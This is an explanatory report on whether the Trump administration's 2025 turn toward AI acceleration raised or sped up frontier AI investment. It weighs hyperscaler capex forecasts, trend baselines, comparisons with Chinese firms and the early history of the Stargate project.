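# Did the 2025 US federal turn toward AI acceleration change the scale or timing of frontier AI investment?

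## The 2025 policy change, the AI building boom and the dispute over its cause

Frontier AI investment is spending on the chips, data centers and electricity supply that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. It was already growing quickly in the United States when Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. From that day, the federal government adopted a series of measures to speed up AI development and data center construction (the 2025 policy turn). In the same months, companies announced US projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The White House says its policy produced the investment. Critics say the companies were already building. Settling the dispute requires estimating how much the companies would have spent, and when, without the policy turn.

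### Who builds, and why it takes years

A handful of very large companies do most of the building. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta run the largest data centers and are called hyperscalers; some counts add Oracle. They use part of the capacity for their own products, and most of them rent out the rest, including to AI developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Outside investors have joined in as the sums have grown. Stargate, the venture of up to $500 billion that Trump presented at the White House on 21 January 2025, has money from OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. It has no federal money (Nover, *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*). Federal AI policy mostly changes the cost, speed or risk of private projects.

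Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Publicly traded companies report it every quarter. Guidance is a company's public forecast of its spending for a coming period. It is useful evidence because it is dated, so guidance from before a measure shows what managers intended before they knew of it. A pledge at a press conference is much looser. It can cover four or five years and include wages as well as buildings, and later accounts don't have to match it.

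A data center takes years to get from site search to operation because each step depends on another. The developer needs land, fiber connections and above all electricity, since a one-gigawatt (GW) campus draws roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The local utility may have to build lines and substations first. A developer that prefers on-site power has to buy turbines and get air permits for them. Construction follows, and the chips go in near the end. In autumn 2024 OpenAI told the Commerce Department that planning and permitting "can be lengthy and complex, particularly for energy infrastructure", according to *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (Boak and Miller, 2025).

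Most of the large data centers that opened in 2025 resulted from decisions made in 2023 or 2024, before the policy change. Server purchases can respond faster, because a company with a finished and powered building can order more chips within months. A policy adopted in January 2025 could therefore affect equipment budgets well before it affected the number of buildings completed.

### The federal measures

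On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three federal sites for gigawatt-scale data centers with new clean power, as Data Center Frontier's *Turning of the Tides* recounts. The legal forum Just Security also notes that large AI infrastructure was a Biden priority. Trump's policy turn should therefore be compared with a continuation of Biden's course, which also favored building, rather than with government inaction.

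| Date | Measure | Bearing on AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's 2023 order on AI safety; declaration of a national energy emergency | Fewer federal duties for AI developers; possible shortcuts for power plants |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | AI dominance becomes federal policy; Action Plan due within 180 days |
| April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs on 57 countries | Higher cost for imported goods without an exemption |
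| May 2025 | Withdrawal of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule | End of a planned set of export controls |
| 4 July 2025 | Tax law | Full expensing: the whole cost of equipment comes off taxable profit in the first year |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan; Executive Order 14318 | Faster federal permits; federal land for data centers |
| December 2025 | Executive order on a national AI policy framework | Push for one national policy on AI |
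| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access to top models before release |
| 12 June 2026 | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Two leading models off the market until 1 July |

The January measures did more to set a direction than to change anyone's costs. In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to write a plan and identify Biden-era actions that stood in its way. The order provides no funding and changes no permits. The energy emergency had more potential to affect construction because it could let agencies waive environmental reviews, but the law firm Pillsbury described that use of emergency powers as untested and sure to face legal challenges.

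Measures that affect a project's budget or schedule more directly came in July. Full expensing lowers the early tax bill on servers. The permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) in the Federal Register, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and it also revoked Biden's order of 14 January. The Action Plan of the same day, quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*, said the permitting system made such construction "almost impossible". A company that announced a project in January could have been responding to the expectation of a tax law, but not to the law itself, which came six months later. Expectations do affect investment, and Trump raised them at the Stargate event by promising emergency declarations and easy approval for on-site power,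 but they are harder to document than a tax deduction.

The table includes the "reciprocal tariffs" that Trump imposed in April 2025 (Colvin, 2026, *The 9 most disruptive deals of Trump's first year back*) because they affected the same budgets at the same time as the measures meant to help. They were not intended to speed up AI, and they raise costs for companies that import servers. Two other entries for 2025 remain. The Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, would have created an export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Harvard Law Review). The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), continues the dominance policy of the January order.

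From June 2026, some federal action ran counter to the turn toward acceleration. PBS NewsHour's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy, out of concern that it could weaken the country's technological lead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A separate clause disclaims any mandatory licensing.

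Ten days later the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

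OpenAI faced the same pressure and confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and Axios titled its article on it *Trump's shadow AI policy*.

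This affects investment through revenue rather than through building permits or server orders. AI developers pay for computing power partly by selling access to models, and that income is less certain when the government can take a model off the market in an evening. A comparison of spending before and after January 2025 therefore cannot treat all federal policy since then as consistently accelerating AI.

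### Who claims what

The White House has attributed the investment to different causes at different times. The White House's *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025), a running list of investments published in April 2025, credits Trump with having "spurred" trillions of dollars and opens with Stargate, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia at $500 billion each. The March 2026 edition, the White House's *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026), credits "America First economic policies" and includes $600 billion from Meta and $50 billion from Anthropic. In the June 2026 order, Trump instead credited the removal of Biden's constraints on AI developers. Trade policy and deregulation are separate causes, so proof that one increased investment would not show whether the other did.

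The totals are unreliable. The entries cover different periods, and some may count the same machines twice, once as Nvidia's output and once as a customer's purchase. The March 2026 edition also contains an apparent error, listing a "$457 billion" transformer factory as part of a $1 billion Hitachi investment.

Some company leaders agree with the White House. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told Trump at the Stargate event, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). Larry Ellison of Oracle said the project would be impossible without Trump, though he also said its first data centers were already under construction. OpenAI's Sam Altman thanked the president for the chance to build in the United States. Fortune reports that Apple's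 Tim Cook has thanked Trump for "setting the tone" for a major US investment.

These people made the investment decisions, so their statements carry some weight. But they were speaking in front of a president with power over their tariffs, permits and export rules, and they risked nothing by praising him. Son had also made similar pledges before, of $50 billion ahead of Trump's first term and $100 billion in December 2024, which Trump urged him to double. Son credited the election, and when he spoke on 21 January 2025 the new administration's AI measures were one day old.

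Critics point to plans and forecasts that predate the Trump administration. "This project was started well before the Trump administration", Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover, and Bade thought the event put a White House brand on it. Boak and Miller add that the financial firm Blackstone forecast in October 2024, before the election, that the United States would see $1 trillion of data-center investment over five years.

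A July 2025 Reuters review, published in Firstpost as *Trump boasts of $14 tn US investment, WH lists just $2.6 tn* (2025), examined the White House list project by project. Just under half of the $2.6 trillion listed had originated under Biden or was repackaged routine spending. At least eight projects had sought or secured important local incentives before Trump took office. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, said in the same article that forecasts of investment in the economy had barely moved despite the announcements. His point is weaker evidence about AI, because data-center spending can rise while other investment falls, leaving the total flat. The review also covers chocolate, yogurt and steel projects, so its figure of just under half is not an estimate for AI.

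Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Trump's leadership and policies turn "hypothetical discussions into firm investment commitments". The two sides disagree partly because the critics date a project from its first plans, while the White House dates it from the final decision. Both can be right about the same factory, and neither date shows what would have happened under another president.

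### Four things a policy can change

Defining "caused the investment" precisely would resolve much of the dispute. A policy can lead companies to spend more in total, spend earlier, build in a different country, or only change how they announce their investments.

The strongest claim is that the policy increased total investment. Additional investment is the part of an announced investment that companies would not have made without the policy. Measuring it requires a baseline estimate of what they would have invested otherwise, based on forecasts, guidance and contracts that predate the policy. Actual spending must then exceed that baseline for a reason other than better chips or more customers.

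Spending moved to an earlier date, or pull-forward, at first looks the same as additional spending. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, and a tax change leads it to buy $20 billion of the second year's servers a year early. Its capex becomes $120 billion in 2026 and $80 billion in 2027, and the total stays at $200 billion. At the end of 2026, an observer sees spending $20 billion above plan, just as if the company had increased its total. The difference shows only in 2027, when spending falls below plan. Distinguishing the two therefore requires knowing when a project got its permit and its power, and how spending changed afterwards.

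At the Stargate event, Trump made a claim about location when he said the money would normally have gone to China or other countries. Altman's and Cook's thanks were also mostly about building in America. US figures alone are not enough to test such a claim, because a data center moved from abroad and a wholly new one both raise the US total. A test would also require the company's worldwide budget and the foreign sites it turned down. Trump named no rejected foreign sites, and the first Stargate site was already under construction in Texas.

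If the policy changed only the announcement, the company builds what it had already planned and credits the president. Apple is the clearest possible example. It promised $350 billion for the US economy in 2018, $430 billion in 2021 and $500 billion in February 2025, with 20,000 jobs each time. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities told Reuters that most of the latest sum "would have happened regardless of who's president". Comparing a pledge with the company's earlier pledges and its reported spending helps test whether only the announcement changed.

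An announcement that follows a policy is compatible with all four, and with no effect at all. Demand for AI had been rising since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which gave companies a reason to build and the government a reason to help them, so investment and government support would have grown together even if neither had influenced the other. Companies also choose when to announce their investments. A firm that settled on a site in December can wait to announce it at a White House ceremony in March, which makes the government appear to have prompted the investment.

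The same caution applies to the critics, since a 2025 policy can still enlarge or speed up a project that began in 2024. Ellison said in January 2025 that ten buildings were going up in Abilene, Texas, and that the number would expand to twenty. The early start is evidence that the federal policy change didn't cause the first ten. Whether Oracle and OpenAI would have added the other ten anyway, and by when, depends on their plans before the election.

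## Estimating what would have been spent without the policy change

Nobody can observe what Amazon or Microsoft would have spent in 2025 if Biden's policies had continued, so a baseline has to be inferred from forecasts that analysts made before the election, the growth of spending up to 2024, or spending in other countries. These methods give very different results. The four largest companies spent $115 billion more in 2025 than in a forecast published the day before the election. Compared with a continuation of their own 2024 growth, the excess is between $10 billion and $39 billion, and that amount includes the effects of every cause, not just federal policy.

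### Forecasts from before the election

The timing of Morgan Stanley's forecast is close to ideal because it was reported on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. *Hyperscalers' massive 2025 capex hike for AI means big wins for NVIDIA* (2024) said that the bank's analyst Brian Nowak expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $300 billion in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, and at least $335 billion in 2026. Data Center Dynamics published the figure for each company. The actual totals below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual tally by the analyst Charles Fitzgerald.

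| Company | Forecast for 2025 ($bn) | Spent in 2025 ($bn) | Excess over forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.4 | 134.7 | 38.3 (40%) |
| Microsoft | 89.9 | 118.0 | 28.1 (31%) |
| Alphabet | 62.6 | 91.5 | 28.9 (46%) |
| Meta | 52.3 | 72.2 | 19.9 (38%) |
| Total | 301.2 | 416.4 | 115.2 (38%) |

The forecast for 2026 was even further off. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $515 billion of spending by the end of September 2026. The four companies' combined guidance for the full year was then $720–740 billion, more than twice what Nowak had expected.

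Some of the $115 billion excess arises because companies define capex differently, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains in the notes to its count. Microsoft includes finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit, while Alphabet reports only cash payments. Fitzgerald's totals include the leases. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* uses a narrower count, which puts 2025 spending at $83.1 billion for Microsoft, $131.8 billion for Amazon and $91.5 billion for Alphabet. Adding roughly $70 billion for Meta, the figure in Carson Group's *Big Tech Capex Plans Are Ballooning*, brings the total to $376 billion. The excess over the forecast then falls to $75 billion, or 25%, and Microsoft spends less than Nowak expected. Nowak's forecast of 25% growth to $300 billion implies a 2024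 base of about $240 billion, which is $11 billion below Fitzgerald's total for that year, so the narrower comparison may well be fairer.

Even $75 billion would be a large effect if the policy turn had caused it, but analysts had been about as wrong the year before. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street consensus estimates implied that capex would grow by roughly 20%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. Biden was president throughout 2024, so no measure from Trump's second term could have caused the first error.

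This check is a placebo test, which applies a method to a case where the suspected cause was absent to see whether it still finds an effect. The method does find one in 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2025) puts growth that year at 62%, so spending was about 35% above the level implied by a 20% forecast. In 2025 spending grew 66%, which put it about 38% above. If analysts normally underestimate spending by as much as they did in 2024, only three percentage points of the 2025 gap could reflect anything new. A difference that small could arise because Goldman's forecast was only "roughly" 20%.

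The errors arise because analysts rely heavily on what companies have already told them. Nowak had just raised the 2025 estimate by 9%, after the companies' third-quarter results. *Why Morgan Stanley says the bull case for AI/cloud capex stocks* reported that early in 2025, Morgan Stanley's tracker of cloud capex for the year rose by $38 billion in ten days, to $353 billion, after new guidance from Amazon and Alphabet. A year later, Alphabet announced that it expected to spend about $180 billion in 2026, when analysts two months earlier had expected $115 billion. The companies also underestimate their own spending. In October 2024, Amazon's guidance for the year was $75 billion, and it ended up spending $83.9 billion. A consensus estimate is mostly a summary of recent company statements with a cautious allowance for growth, and analysts don't intend it as a prediction of what would happen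 without a particular policy.

Analysts also underestimated capex after the policy was known. On 18 December 2025, five months after the tax law and the permitting order, the consensus forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2026 was $527 billion. By August 2026 it had risen by about half, to $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The simpler explanation is that analysts underestimated demand for AI, since they had made the same error in 2024, before the measures existed, though they may instead have underestimated the measures' effects.

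By 7 February 2025 the four companies planned to spend more than $320 billion that year, according to *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times. Roughly $20 billion of the excess over Nowak's forecast had therefore appeared within three weeks of the inauguration, before any federal measure had changed the cost of a server or a building. The rest appeared later in the year, when policy measures were arriving and demand was also growing, so the timing of the excess doesn't settle whether policy caused it.

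### Extending the trend

A trend baseline replaces the analysts' judgment with the companies' own record. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager, puts spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The calculation takes three steps:

- Growth in 2024: 241 ÷ 154 = 1.565, an increase of about 56%.
- Baseline for 2025, assuming the same growth again: 241 × 1.565 = $377 billion.
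- Left to explain: 416 − 377 = $39 billion, or 10% of the baseline.

The $39 billion reflects the combined effect of everything that was new in 2025, including better models, more paying customers, stronger competition between the companies and more expensive components, as well as the tax law and the rest of the policy turn. Tariffs could have raised the total by making servers more expensive, or lowered it by discouraging companies from buying them.

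The result depends on the growth rate from a single year, 2024, which was unusual. Spending had fallen from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's figures. Amazon was coming out of two years of reduced spending after its pandemic expansion, and Meta had cut capex in 2023 while it redirected its budget toward AI. Part of the 56% growth in 2024 was therefore a recovery that would not repeat in 2025. This suggests that the baseline of $377 billion is too high and that the policy might account for more than a share of $39 billion.

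*Webscale Market Review, 4Q24*, which covers 22 companies worldwide, reports year-over-year capex growth of 26%, 53%, 61% and 78% in the four quarters of 2024, so spending was still accelerating at the end of the year. A baseline that used the fourth-quarter growth rate instead of the annual average would be higher than actual spending in 2025.

Other reasonable choices give other answers.

| Assumption about 2025 | Baseline ($bn) | Left to explain ($bn) |
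|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth of 2020–2024 (26%) | 303 | 113 (37%) |
| Same increase in dollars as in 2024 | 328 | 88 (27%) |
| Same percentage growth as in 2024, Vanguard's figures | 377 | 39 (10%) |
| Same percentage growth as in 2024, Platformonomics' figures | 407 | 10 (2%) |
| Growth of the last quarter of 2024 (78%) | 429 | −13 (−3%) |

The first row is within $2 billion of Morgan Stanley's forecast. That may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with analysts expecting growth to slow from the 2024 boom to its earlier, slower pace. *Webscale Market Review* did expect a slowdown, calling the 2024 growth rates "unsustainable".

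The two rows that repeat 2024's percentage growth differ only in their data. Platformonomics and Vanguard both report $416 billion for 2025, but Platformonomics' 2024 total is $10 billion higher, at $251 billion. The higher total raises both the starting point and the 2024 growth rate, which cuts the remainder from 10% to 2%. The baseline therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats leases and similar items. Repeating 2024's growth is still the best of the five choices because it uses the most recent full year, when companies were already buying for AI. It supports a remainder between 2% and 10%, though the true figure could be lower or higher.

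The policy's effect could be larger than 10%, however. The method assumes that growth would have continued at its 2024 rate, but growth that fast often slows. If growth had dropped to 40% without the policy turn, the baseline would be $337 billion, and $79 billion would need explaining. A slowdown was plausible. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its data center construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its capex growth would ease, before it changed course a quarter later.

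However, physical supply limited how much any policy could add in 2025. Venkat Somala found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the bottlenecks on AI chip production that year were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. A US tax deduction or permit does not create more packaging capacity within months. It can help a US company outbid another buyer, and the resulting higher prices would raise capex in dollars, but the number of AI chips in the world would hardly change in the short run.

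There was no visible jump in early 2025 either. The same series, which covers 22 companies, grew 67.2% in the first quarter, down from 78% the quarter before, according to *Webscale Market Tracker, 1q25*. Most of the equipment delivered that quarter had been ordered under Biden, so the growth rate is weak evidence about the effect of the later measures, but it is some evidence against an immediate surge when Trump took office.

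Epoch AI's growth estimate looks like a better baseline than any single year's growth because it covers a longer period. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* that the capex of five companies, the four above and Oracle, has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of 70% from Vanguard's 2024 total gives $410 billion for 2025, which leaves only $6 billion to explain.

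Finding that 2025 spending was on trend is close to circular, because the trend was fitted partly to 2025 spending. Epoch fitted an exponential curve to quarterly spending from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, which gave annual growth of 72% (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%). Four of those eleven quarters are in 2025. If the policy change raised spending in those quarters, it also raised the curve, which makes the spending look normal. Fitting the curve only to data through the end of 2024 and projecting it forward would avoid this problem, but would leave only seven quarters to fit.

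Epoch's later finding has the same limitation. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against a projected $155.1 billion. Growth was therefore still on its 2023–2025 path, but this does not show whether the policy change helped keep it there.

Guidance for 2026 implies that spending will rise by about three quarters over 2025. This counts against pull-forward as the main explanation, since spending moved into 2025 from later years would have left a dip afterwards. Some spending could still have been pulled forward, but the amount would have to be small compared with the overall growth.

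### Spending outside the United States

Comparing American companies with foreign ones can help separate the effect of worldwide demand from that of American policy. ChatGPT and its successors created demand for AI in many countries, while US permits and tax deductions mainly affect projects in the United States. If foreign companies raised their spending as quickly as American ones, demand is probably the main explanation, but if American companies raised theirs faster, something particular to the United States may have helped. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the foreign companies faced similar demand and American policy did not affect them.

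China has the only other group of companies that spends on a comparable kind of project at anything near this scale. The results vary greatly from one company to the next:

- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, spent 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, an increase of 3%, according to its results in Utusan Malaysia's *AI Strengthened Existing Core Businesses* (2026).
- Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, raised its investment from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, an increase of 47%, as BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported.
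- ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, publishes no comparable accounts. Analysts at Zheshang Securities expected it to double its capex to 160 billion yuan in 2025, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*, which implies about 80 billion in 2024. A Financial Times report relayed by Crypto News Navigator put the 2025 figure at about 150 billion, an increase of nearly 90%.

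The three Chinese companies' combined spending rose 46%, from about 243 billion to 355 billion yuan. The four American companies' spending grew 66%, by Platformonomics' count. If it had grown at the Chinese companies' rate, it would have been about $367 billion in 2025. The actual total was about $50 billion, or 14%, higher, which leaves that amount for influences specific to the United States.

That figure depends on including Tencent. Without it, Alibaba and ByteDance together grew 66%, the same rate as the American companies, which leaves no remainder. There is also good reason to leave Tencent out. Its capex had already tripled in 2024, from $3.4 billion to $10.7 billion, and it planned a further increase, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. It then fell short of its plans because it couldn't get enough advanced AI chips, as Reuters' *Tencent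 pledges higher AI investment in 2026 after chip curbs* (2026) reported, and American export controls were the obstacle.

China makes a poor comparison mainly because of US export controls. They hold down Chinese spending, which makes American growth look exceptional even if US domestic policy had no effect. They may also have increased American spending directly. When packaging and memory limit the world's supply of AI chips, a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to Tencent is available to Microsoft. The controls predate Trump's second term, so any such increase would come mostly from earlier policy, not the 2025 change.

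Chinese governments have their own acceleration policy. Regional governments offer land, access to green energy, infrastructure subsidies, faster approvals and tax incentives, according to a Moody's Ratings report summarized in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. These incentives raise Chinese investment or lower its cost, which would make the effect of American policy look smaller in a comparison with China. Land and construction are also cheaper in China, so a given amount of spending there builds more capacity.

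The comparison reverses in 2026, with Chinese spending growing faster than American. Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion, up 115% from $65 billion in 2025, while the four American companies are heading for growth of around 75%. Tencent's capex in the June quarter was 176% higher than a year earlier, and Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was considering more than twice its 2025 budget. The method would now imply that American policy had reduced American investment, which is implausible. More likely, the Chinese companies are catching up from a low base after a year of shortages. They still spend far less than the six largest American hyperscalers, which plan to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) reported from the same Moody's study.

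Company totals are also a poor guide to where the money is spent, because Amazon and Microsoft build in Europe and Asia as well as in the United States. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated AI investment for the year at about $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States, about $200 billion less than the hyperscalers' capex of $794 billion. Goldman subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then was for AI, and divided the money between countries using the reported locations of announced projects. Those locations are weak evidence of where the money is spent, because companies announce projects loosely.

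Capacity figures provide a rough check for Europe and the rest of the world. The United States holds 55% of the world's hyperscale data center capacity, up from 52% three years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Channel Dive. American capacity therefore grew about 13% relative to capacity in all other countries combined, which is modest for a boom centered on American companies. Most of those three years came before the policy turn, and the figures combine Europe with China and the Gulf, which were under quite different rules.

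The policy turn directly changed the Gulf states' position, so they are not a suitable comparison. Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have let companies in a group of close allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the chips from China and other adversaries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the capped group, as were some members of the European Union, including Poland. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule.

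While Trump was touring the Gulf that week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and several partners followed with Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project on the site. The rule would still have allowed individual export licenses, so some of the chips in those plans may not have required its withdrawal. But withdrawing it removed a cap that would have made projects of that size much harder to promise.

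Growth in the Gulf after May 2025 is therefore partly a result of the policy turn, and subtracting it from American growth would hide some of the policy's effect. The withdrawal also made building abroad easier, which complicates Trump's claim at the Stargate event that the money would otherwise have gone abroad. Chips sent to Abu Dhabi come out of the same limited supply as chips for Texas, although American companies earn revenue from the sales and can reinvest it at home.

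### Anticipation and the missing causal estimate

All of these baselines treat 2024 as unaffected by the policy. But companies and investors can act on what they expect, and before the election many considered a Trump victory likely enough to plan for.

Investors clearly anticipated a change in policy before Trump took office. *The Value of Corporate Political Alignment* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) matched the share prices of 71 firms with their campaign contributions and with prediction-market odds. Each one-percentage-point rise in Trump's chance of winning opened a 0.25% gap between the returns of Republican-affiliated and Democrat-affiliated firms. The gap appeared within an hour and lasted for 60 trading days. After the assassination attempt on Trump on 13 July 2024, Republican-affiliated firms gained 1.2% on the others in a single trading day. *Market winners and losers from Trump election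 win* (Axios, 2024) reported that hopes of looser regulation sent money into the shares of large technology companies and banks the day after the election.

A share price can respond within the hour because trading is cheap and reversible, unlike building a data center. Fitzgerald wrote that the spending in 2024 had "been in process for years", and growth had already reached 53% in the second quarter of 2024, months before the election. Companies could have placed extra server orders in the autumn, but no published figures identify any.

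Even a small amount of anticipation would matter for the trend calculation. Suppose companies spent $10 billion, or 4%, of the $241 billion in Vanguard's 2024 total only because they expected Trump to win. Without it, spending would have been $231 billion and growth 50%. The baseline for 2025 would then drop to about $347 billion, and the amount left to explain would rise from $39 billion to about $70 billion, or 20% of the baseline. Morgan Stanley's forecast could have the same problem if Nowak had already allowed for friendlier policy, but the stated reason for the estimate was the opportunity in generative AI.

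As of December 2026, there appears to be no published event study or other causal estimate of how the policy turn affected AI investment. The closest research is on the stock market's reaction to the election. An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market, and attributes the difference to the news. *The comeback effect*, by Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, used this method and found significant gains in US shares in the first trading session after Trump's victory, followed by a modest reversal. Small companies gained the most, which does not particularly support the idea that investors saw the result mainly as good news for the largest data center builders.

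An event study of the Stargate announcement would be difficult because the method detects only the part of the news that investors did not expect. AI shares rose on the news, but Morningstar's Eric Compton said in *AI Stocks Jump on Trump’s $500 Billion Stargate Announcement* that it came as no surprise after Trump's earlier comments, and that details of the funding were vague. The window for measuring the reaction was also short, because between 24 and 27 January 2025, within a week of the announcement, markets reacted to R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia alone lost $600 billion of market value in one day. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares returns in that period but states that they are unadjusted and do not estimate causal effects.

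Even a clean result would show the effect on share prices rather than on investment. Share prices reflect expected profit, and they can fall even as a company invests more. In early 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet each lost about $200 billion in market value after announcing steep increases in capital spending and reporting disappointing cloud growth. A policy could also make a company more valuable without leading it to build anything.

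## Stargate: what existed before the White House announcement and what followed

Company-wide totals can't show which projects a policy affected. A single project is easier to examine because it leaves dated records, such as permit filings, equipment orders and satellite images. A policy can't have caused steps taken before it. For later steps, the test is whether the project needed something only the federal government could provide, such as a federal permit or federal land.

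About one eighth of the capacity planned at Stargate's first seven US sites was under construction before Trump took office. Work on the rest began later, and most of the approvals known to have mattered came from states. The federal government has a clearer role in a separate campus in southern Ohio, which OpenAI agreed to lease in August 2026.

### Plans and permits before January 2025

The name Stargate predates the second Trump administration. In March 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a US supercomputer called Stargate for 2028, part of a project that could cost $100 billion. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* relayed that Microsoft would probably pay for the project and that Stargate was the last of five phases, with a smaller machine due around 2026. The cost estimate came from two unnamed people,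 so it is better evidence of the companies' ambition than of a budget.

By September 2024 Altman was asking the Biden White House for support. The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* described a document in which OpenAI argued for data centers of 5 GW each in several states. Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear power company Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman was talking about five to seven of them, or 25–35 GW in total. Dominguez didn't think even one was feasible on a useful schedule.

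Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI, in its document, put the cost of one 5 GW site at $100 billion and estimated the economic benefits for twelve states. Four of those states (Texas, Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin) now have six of the seven Stargate sites. This is only weak evidence of an early site plan, because the list included most of the country's largest states.

This lobbying partly supports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI clearly wanted sites on this scale before the election. It also told officials that it needed policies favorable to data centers, when it had no reason to flatter Trump. But companies lobbying for help tend to exaggerate their need, and OpenAI's argument was largely about location. In a letter to the Commerce Department, it estimated that investors had $175 billion waiting for infrastructure projects worldwide and wrote, "The question isn't whether that money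 will be spent, but where."

Meanwhile, a smaller project was going up in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI had grown frustrated with the pace of Microsoft's construction and was looking for capacity elsewhere. The developer, Crusoe, was building the site for Oracle, and Microsoft was to lease the capacity that OpenAI would use. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects, reports that Crusoe applied to Texas for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant five months before the White House event, and the state approved it six days later. It also reports that work on the first two buildings started in September 2024 and that Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December.

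The specific help Trump offered on 21 January was with on-site power. The only Stargate site under construction at that point already had Texas's approval for a power plant, granted in August 2024.

SoftBank's $100 billion pledge of December 2024 is harder to classify because it came after the election but before the inauguration. Bisnow noted that Son made it beside Trump at Mar-a-Lago. The date fits Son's claim that the election was decisive, but SoftBank may equally have held the announcement for the president-elect. A month later the Stargate partners promised to deploy $100 billion immediately, and since SoftBank was the main financier, the two sums may overlap.

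### The promises of 21 January 2025

The partners' written commitment was less firm than Trump's description of it. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and will begin deploying $100 billion immediately. According to Just Security, Trump told the audience that it would invest "$500 billion at least". SoftBank was to take on much of the financial burden, and OpenAI was to run the operation.

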